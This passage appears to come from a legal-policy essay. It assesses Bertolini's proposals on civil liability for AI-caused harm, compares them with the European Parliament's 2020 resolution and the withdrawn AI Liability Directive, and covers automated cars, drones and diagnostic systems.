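The evidence supports a narrower claim than Bertolini's, which is that nobody has shown that liability adds much safety for widely sold, well-regulated products. Many AI applications are too new to fit that description. Bertolini also doesn't consistently treat liability as irrelevant to behaviour. He argues elsewhere in the study that liability rules influence which technologies succeed, and he wants to hold liable the party that can control the risk. If only compensation mattered, the legislator could choose whoever could insure most cheaply,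 regardless of who controls the risk.

Bertolini's scheme would give producers a financial reason to prevent accidents, whether or not he intends it to. If a producer pays €300,000 a year for 50 accidents, a software fix that prevents half of them would save it €150,000 a year, as long as it pays the claims itself or its insurer adjusts the premium to the producer's accident record.

### When prevention and insurance point to different parties

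The party that can prevent an accident most easily may be bad at insuring against it. Marginal Revolution describes the pilots and owners of small aircraft as the "least cost avoiders", but before 1994 the manufacturers were paying for accidents involving planes they had sold decades earlier. Similarly, only the owner of an automated car can make sure that it gets its updates and repairs, while the producer can spread the cost of accidents over 100,000 cars. Bertolini lists the abilities to identify, control and manage a risk but doesn't explain which should prevail when they point to different parties.

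Recourse is the best available answer. The producer could pay the pedestrian, then recover the money from an owner who had ignored a critical update. Britain's law on automated vehicles already gives insurers a similar right. Recourse only works if the owner has the money. For most private owners, a higher premium or a car that cannot drive itself until it is updated would probably be a better incentive to install updates.

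### The four case studies

Bertolini applies the procedure to four classes of application. The existing law is that of 2020.

| Application | Existing law | Verdict | Who should pay the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Workplace safety law, national insurance for workers | Adequate, no change needed | Employer |
| Drones | EU safety and insurance rules, national liability law | Partly adequate, harmonisation useful but not urgent | Operator |
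| Automated cars | National traffic law, compulsory motor insurance, 1985 Directive | Inadequate, EU act urgently needed | Producer or owner |
| AI for medical diagnosis | National malpractice law, possibly the 1985 Directive | Inadequate, reform urgently needed | Hospital or producer, with doctors shielded |

In the two fields where he considers reform urgent, Bertolini does not choose between two parties who could be held liable, though he insists that the legislator must choose one. This is a gap in the study, because its method is supposed to identify one clear defendant.

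The one-stop-shop approach already applies to industrial robots. A worker injured by a robot on the factory floor claims from social insurance or her employer, whether the robot was defective or a colleague was careless. The employer can then claim against the manufacturer or installer, usually under a contract between professionals with comparable expertise. Bertolini is less certain about visitors to the factory, who would depend on national liability law. Someone who buys an exoskeleton for personal use would face the usual problems of product liability.

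Most member states already impose some form of strict liability for drones, usually on the operator or the owner, but Ireland and the Czech Republic require proof of fault. EU law makes operators insure many drones, but it exempts model aircraft under 20 kg, so cover for those depends on national rules. Bertolini recommends strict liability for the operator throughout the EU, without a cap, because drone accidents are unlikely to be catastrophic. For private drones he would hold the owner liable, alone or together with the operator, which departs slightly from his single-defendant rule. He also suggests using insurance premiums to finance a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified drones.

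Bertolini is concerned that traffic law and product liability increasingly overlap for automated cars. EU law already requires motor insurance that covers pedestrians and passengers, and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. A pedestrian is therefore better off than the example of the six defendants implies, especially in countries where the car's owner is strictly liable. But the insurer normally pays only if the insured person is liable, and in some countries liability still depends on fault. Bertolini therefore wants an EU act that makes either the producer or the owner strictly liable. He expects the choice to influence whether carmakers remove the human driver or offer automation as an option. The EU does not appear to have adopted a liability act for automated cars since the study, so national traffic law and product liability still apply side by side.

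Medical diagnosis is the hardest case. Suppose that a diagnostic system is right 95% of the time, as its producer claims. Of 1,000 patients, 50 will get a wrong answer even though the system works as promised, so Bertolini doubts that these patients could prove the system defective. They might sue the doctor for following its advice. But a doctor who wrongly rejects the advice also risks liability, because courts may treat an accurate system much as they treat medical guidelines. No court had yet decided such a case when the study was published, but Bertolini predicts that doctors will protect themselves by deferring to the system and ordering unnecessary tests.

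Bertolini proposes shielding doctors from liability and making the hospital, or the diagnostic system's producer or provider, strictly and even absolutely liable. The hospital seems the better choice, because it can insure itself and can also train and supervise the doctors, who are best placed to catch the system's mistakes. Even under strict liability, a patient may still have to prove that a correct diagnosis would have made a difference, because she was already ill, unlike a healthy pedestrian hit by a car.

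## How the study compares with Parliament's October 2020 resolution and later EU policy

Bertolini wrote for a committee that was already drafting the kind of law he opposed. The German conservative Axel Voss was its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. His *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (2020) is dated 4 May, about two months before Bertolini finished the study. Parliament adopted a revised version on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files.

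No document shows that the study influenced the resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution opens with a list of documents that members took into account, including the Expert Group's report, an assessment by Parliament's research service and a 2016 robotics study for the committee that also commissioned Bertolini's. Bertolini's study is not on the list. In his 2025 study, he nevertheless counts his own work among the expert recommendations that the resolution reflects. Members of the committee may well have read the 2020 study, since they had commissioned it. But the main idea that he and Parliament share was already under discussion. Parltrack records that in May 2020 the transport committee was debating a text that would hold an operator liable when it was "best positioned to manage the risks".

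### Voss's draft and the case for a list

Voss wanted to leave most liability law alone. He thought the 1985 Directive worked for claims against producers, and that fault-based law usually worked for claims against hackers. He saw a gap in claims against whoever was using an AI system, because victims would often be unable to prove that this person was at fault. He called this person the "deployer" and compared them to the owner of a car or a pet, who controls something that can endanger the public unpredictably.

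Voss therefore proposed strict liability for deployers of high-risk AI systems. A system was high-risk if it had a significant potential to cause random, unpredictable harm when operating autonomously. That potential depended on how severe and how likely the harm was and how people used the system. Voss listed five kinds of high-risk system: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. The Commission would review the list every six months. Deployers of all other AI systems would be liable unless they could prove that they had taken care.

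One advantage of a list is that companies can check whether they need insurance, and victims can check whether they have to prove fault, before anyone goes to court. Another is that it limits the strictest rule to a few systems. Voss also had a reason to concentrate on public places. A passer-by has not agreed to the drone overhead and has no contract with its deployer, whereas a patient has usually consented to surgery.

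### Bertolini's objections

Bertolini directs most of his criticism of the high-risk category at the Expert Group, which had proposed a similar scheme. He considers the group's definition circular because it sets no threshold for how severe or frequent harm must be, so a technology is high-risk whenever the legislator decides it is. Calculating the risk would require accident data, which new technologies lack. In 2020 there was too little data even to show that automated cars would be safer than human drivers.

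This is a good objection to claims that the risk has been measured, but legislators can act without measuring it. Several member states, including Italy and Hungary, already have special liability rules for dangerous activities.

Bertolini also argues that the severity of harm would be the wrong test even if someone could measure it. Small losses, unlike large ones, often don't justify the cost of suing, so strict liability would make the most difference to people with small claims, whom the high-risk test leaves out.

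I find this only partly convincing, because the list classifies systems, not accidents. A car can kill someone or dent a bumper, and under Voss's proposal its deployer would be strictly liable for both. The objection holds for systems that mostly cause minor damage, such as smart-home devices. But people with severe injuries may also need strict liability, since a large budget for experts doesn't help if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

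Bertolini's criticism of the examples is stronger. The Expert Group had in mind fairly heavy objects moving through public places at some speed, and Voss's list follows much the same pattern. It omits diagnostic software and trading systems, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a falling drone. Bertolini adds that a robot in a closed factory may be more dangerous than one that cleans streets, and that visitors to private places may also be unaware of the risks. He also asks why the law should favour fixed robots over mobile ones. Even when two systems are equally risky, the right defendant may differ.

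Bertolini objects to the term "deployer", as he does to "operator", because it could cover several people at once. Voss defined the deployer as the person who decides on the use of the system, controls the risk and benefits from the operation. He expected that several people might meet this definition and made them all jointly liable, but Bertolini wanted the law to name one party.

Voss and Bertolini also disagreed about compensation. Voss set the same caps for every high-risk system and excluded non-material harm, such as distress. He argued that existing laws on discrimination and data protection dealt better with many such harms. Bertolini opposed uniform caps and thought that excluding whole categories of damage could conflict with national constitutions.

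### What Parliament adopted

Parliament kept Voss's division between strict liability for listed systems and presumed fault for the rest. The liable party, now called the "operator", could not escape strict liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Its main defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control. It would owe less if the victim was partly to blame, and nothing if the victim was solely to blame.

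The operator of an unlisted system could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. The operator would still have to pay for damage caused by a hacker who was untraceable or had no money.

However, Parliament removed Voss's five entries and left the list blank. Members agreed by a huge majority to impose strict liability on high-risk systems without saying which systems were high-risk. They added a safeguard for systems that the Commission had not yet assessed. If one caused repeated serious incidents, its operator would be strictly liable even though the system was not on the list.

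Parliament also widened the group of possible defendants to include both "frontend" and "backend" operators. A frontend operator has some control over the risk and benefits from the system's operation, while a backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. For a driverless taxi, these might be the taxi company and the firm that runs its software remotely. Voss had wanted to treat backend operators like producers and leave them out of the new regulation. Under the resolution, each operator would be liable to the victim for the full amount, and the two would then divide the compensation according to how much control each had. Product liability law would still apply to a backend operator that was also the producer.

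The caps moved even further from Bertolini's position. Suppose a driverless shuttle injures five people and each loses €1 million. Under Voss's cap of €10 million per operation, all five could recover their full loss. Parliament reduced the cap to €2 million and required victims of the same operation to share it, so each would receive €400,000. They could still sue the producer for the rest under product liability law, but they would have to prove a defect.

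| | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Bertolini's study, July 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | One class at a time | All AI systems |
| Strict liability | Five listed kinds of system | Classes where existing law fails | Listed systems, but the list is blank |
| Other systems | Presumed fault | Existing law | Presumed fault |
| Who pays the victim | Deployer, or several jointly | One party named for each class | Frontend and backend operators, jointly |
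| Cap for death and injury | €10 million per operation | Separate cap for each class, if any | €2 million per operation |
| Non-material harm | Excluded | No exclusions at EU level | Covered if significant and if it causes a verifiable economic loss |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Compulsory where insurers have enough data | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Legal personality for AI | No | Possible, but rarely the best tool | No |

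Parliament and Bertolini still agreed on much. Both tied liability to control of a risk, gave the party that paid a right of recourse and preferred a directly applicable regulation. Parliament even accepted, as Voss had in his draft, that sector-specific rules were "preferable", but it thought a general framework was necessary to guarantee equal standards across the EU. They disagreed more sharply about the 1985 Directive. Parliament called it an effective means of compensation that needed updating, while Bertolini thought it failed many victims.

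### The dispute over joint liability

In his 2025 study, Bertolini praises the resolution for proposing a truly strict rule, but criticises its use of joint liability. In the textbook case for joint liability, two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet hits a third person. Nobody can tell who fired it, but both hunters did the same dangerous thing, so it seems fair to hold both liable.

Bertolini argues that it is often unclear which of several possible causes led to an AI accident. For instance, if a driver crashes because his robotic arm misread a nerve signal, the company that maintained the arm may have done nothing wrong. Bertolini reads the resolution as making each operator liable only for the risk it controlled. On this reading, a victim who sued only one operator could lose, so she would have to sue them all.

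The resolution's wording better supports a simpler reading, in which the victim can claim against any of the operators. It makes the operator of a high-risk system liable for any harm the system causes, and if there are several operators, it makes them jointly liable. Their degrees of control matter only when they later divide the cost among themselves.

Bertolini objects that under joint liability, every operator would have to insure against the same accident. That would be wasteful, but it is a much smaller problem than leaving the victim to guess whom to sue. The victim would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm, whether the operators were jointly liable or there was a single defendant.

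### The AI Liability Directive

Parliament can ask for a law, but generally only the Commission can propose one. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that was much more modest than the regulation Parliament had requested. It left national fault-based law in place and was meant to make fault easier to prove.

A patient's tumour might go undetected because a hospital's diagnostic system misread a scan. Under the proposal, she could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about the system if it was high-risk, her claim was plausible and she had first tried to get the evidence herself. If she showed that the hospital had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had led to the system's mistake. The hospital could try to rebut this presumption, and she would still have to show that the mistake had harmed her.

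The Commission chose this approach to interfere as little as possible with national law, but Bertolini thinks it would have interfered more than a separate strict-liability rule with a narrow scope. Countries define fault and causation differently, and the directive would have added its own versions of both to every fault-based rule that might apply to AI. He expected judges to disagree about how much a claimant had to prove, and many to fall back on more familiar national rules. His argument is plausible, but nobody can test it because the directive never took effect.

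In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Voss, who was also the rapporteur for this directive, publicly opposed the decision. Bertolini describes concern about over-regulation as the main argument for withdrawal. He replies that without an EU law, companies would face more rules, because each country would develop its own. Italy, for example, was already considering a bill on AI.

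But Bertolini judged that adopting the directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because a weak EU law would make a better one harder to pass. His study therefore supports the Commission's view that the text was flawed, but not the Commission's decision to withdraw the directive without a replacement.

### What Bertolini proposed in 2025

Bertolini preferred turning the directive into a strict-liability law for high-risk systems, ideally a regulation. A single operator who controls the system and benefits from it would be liable, with a right of recourse. Force majeure would be the main defence, though he was open to another where the victim had been totally reckless.

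Much of this comes from the 2020 study, as does Bertolini's continued opposition to uniform caps. He also wanted the law to cover damage to the AI system itself, so that the owner of the autonomous car with the faulty sensor could recover the €1,200 of damage to her own car.

Bertolini's main change was to adopt the high-risk category, which he had rejected in 2020. By then, the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, had built many of its obligations around that category. He argues that a liability law with a different classification would be hard to coordinate with the Act. Limiting the law to high-risk systems would also exclude harmless products, and the Commission can amend parts of the Act's classification as technology changes.

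This practical argument does not resolve his earlier objections. Bertolini himself says the Act's categories reflect political choices rather than measured risk. Two industrial robots might use AI to avoid obstacles in similar settings, yet only one might count as high-risk. People with small claims involving low-risk systems, whom he had defended in 2020, would get nothing from the new law.

The AI Act's high-risk category avoids one fault of Voss's list because it includes software for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring as well as physical machines. But it is less clear than a list. A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk and document its reasons, and Bertolini found no procedure for settling the question before a dispute reached court. He therefore wanted an official way to certify a system's status, and he acknowledged that Parliament's idea of an explicit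 list might have offered more certainty. He also did not want a separate regime for systems outside the high-risk category, because the Act defines AI so broadly that such a regime could gradually replace much of national liability law.

Bertolini is less consistent about having a single defendant. As an alternative to a new definition of "operator", he suggests using the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses it in a professional capacity. If the legislator chose these terms, he would prefer to make both strictly liable. He argues that the victim would still know whom to sue, because the facts would show whose product or service was involved.

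This works well for the pedestrian on the zebra crossing, provided that the car's system counts as high-risk. If a driverless taxi hits her, she can claim from the taxi company as the deployer. If a private owner is using the car for a personal trip, there is no professional deployer, so she can claim from the provider. It works less well in medicine. A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic system would be a deployer and therefore strictly liable, although in 2020 Bertolini wanted to shield doctors. He even suggests that joint liability could give victims extra protection, which fits poorly with his criticism of the resolution.

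As a compromise, Bertolini would have accepted a fault-based rule for high-risk systems, modelled on the one Parliament had proposed for unlisted systems. Providers and deployers would avoid liability by proving they had met their specific duties, including those under the AI Act. Victims would get less protection than under strict liability, but courts would apply one EU rule instead of fitting new presumptions into many national rules.

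Both versions depended on rewriting the AI Liability Directive. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, three months after the study appeared, so either version would now need a new proposal. Without one, people harmed by AI have to rely on product liability and national law.
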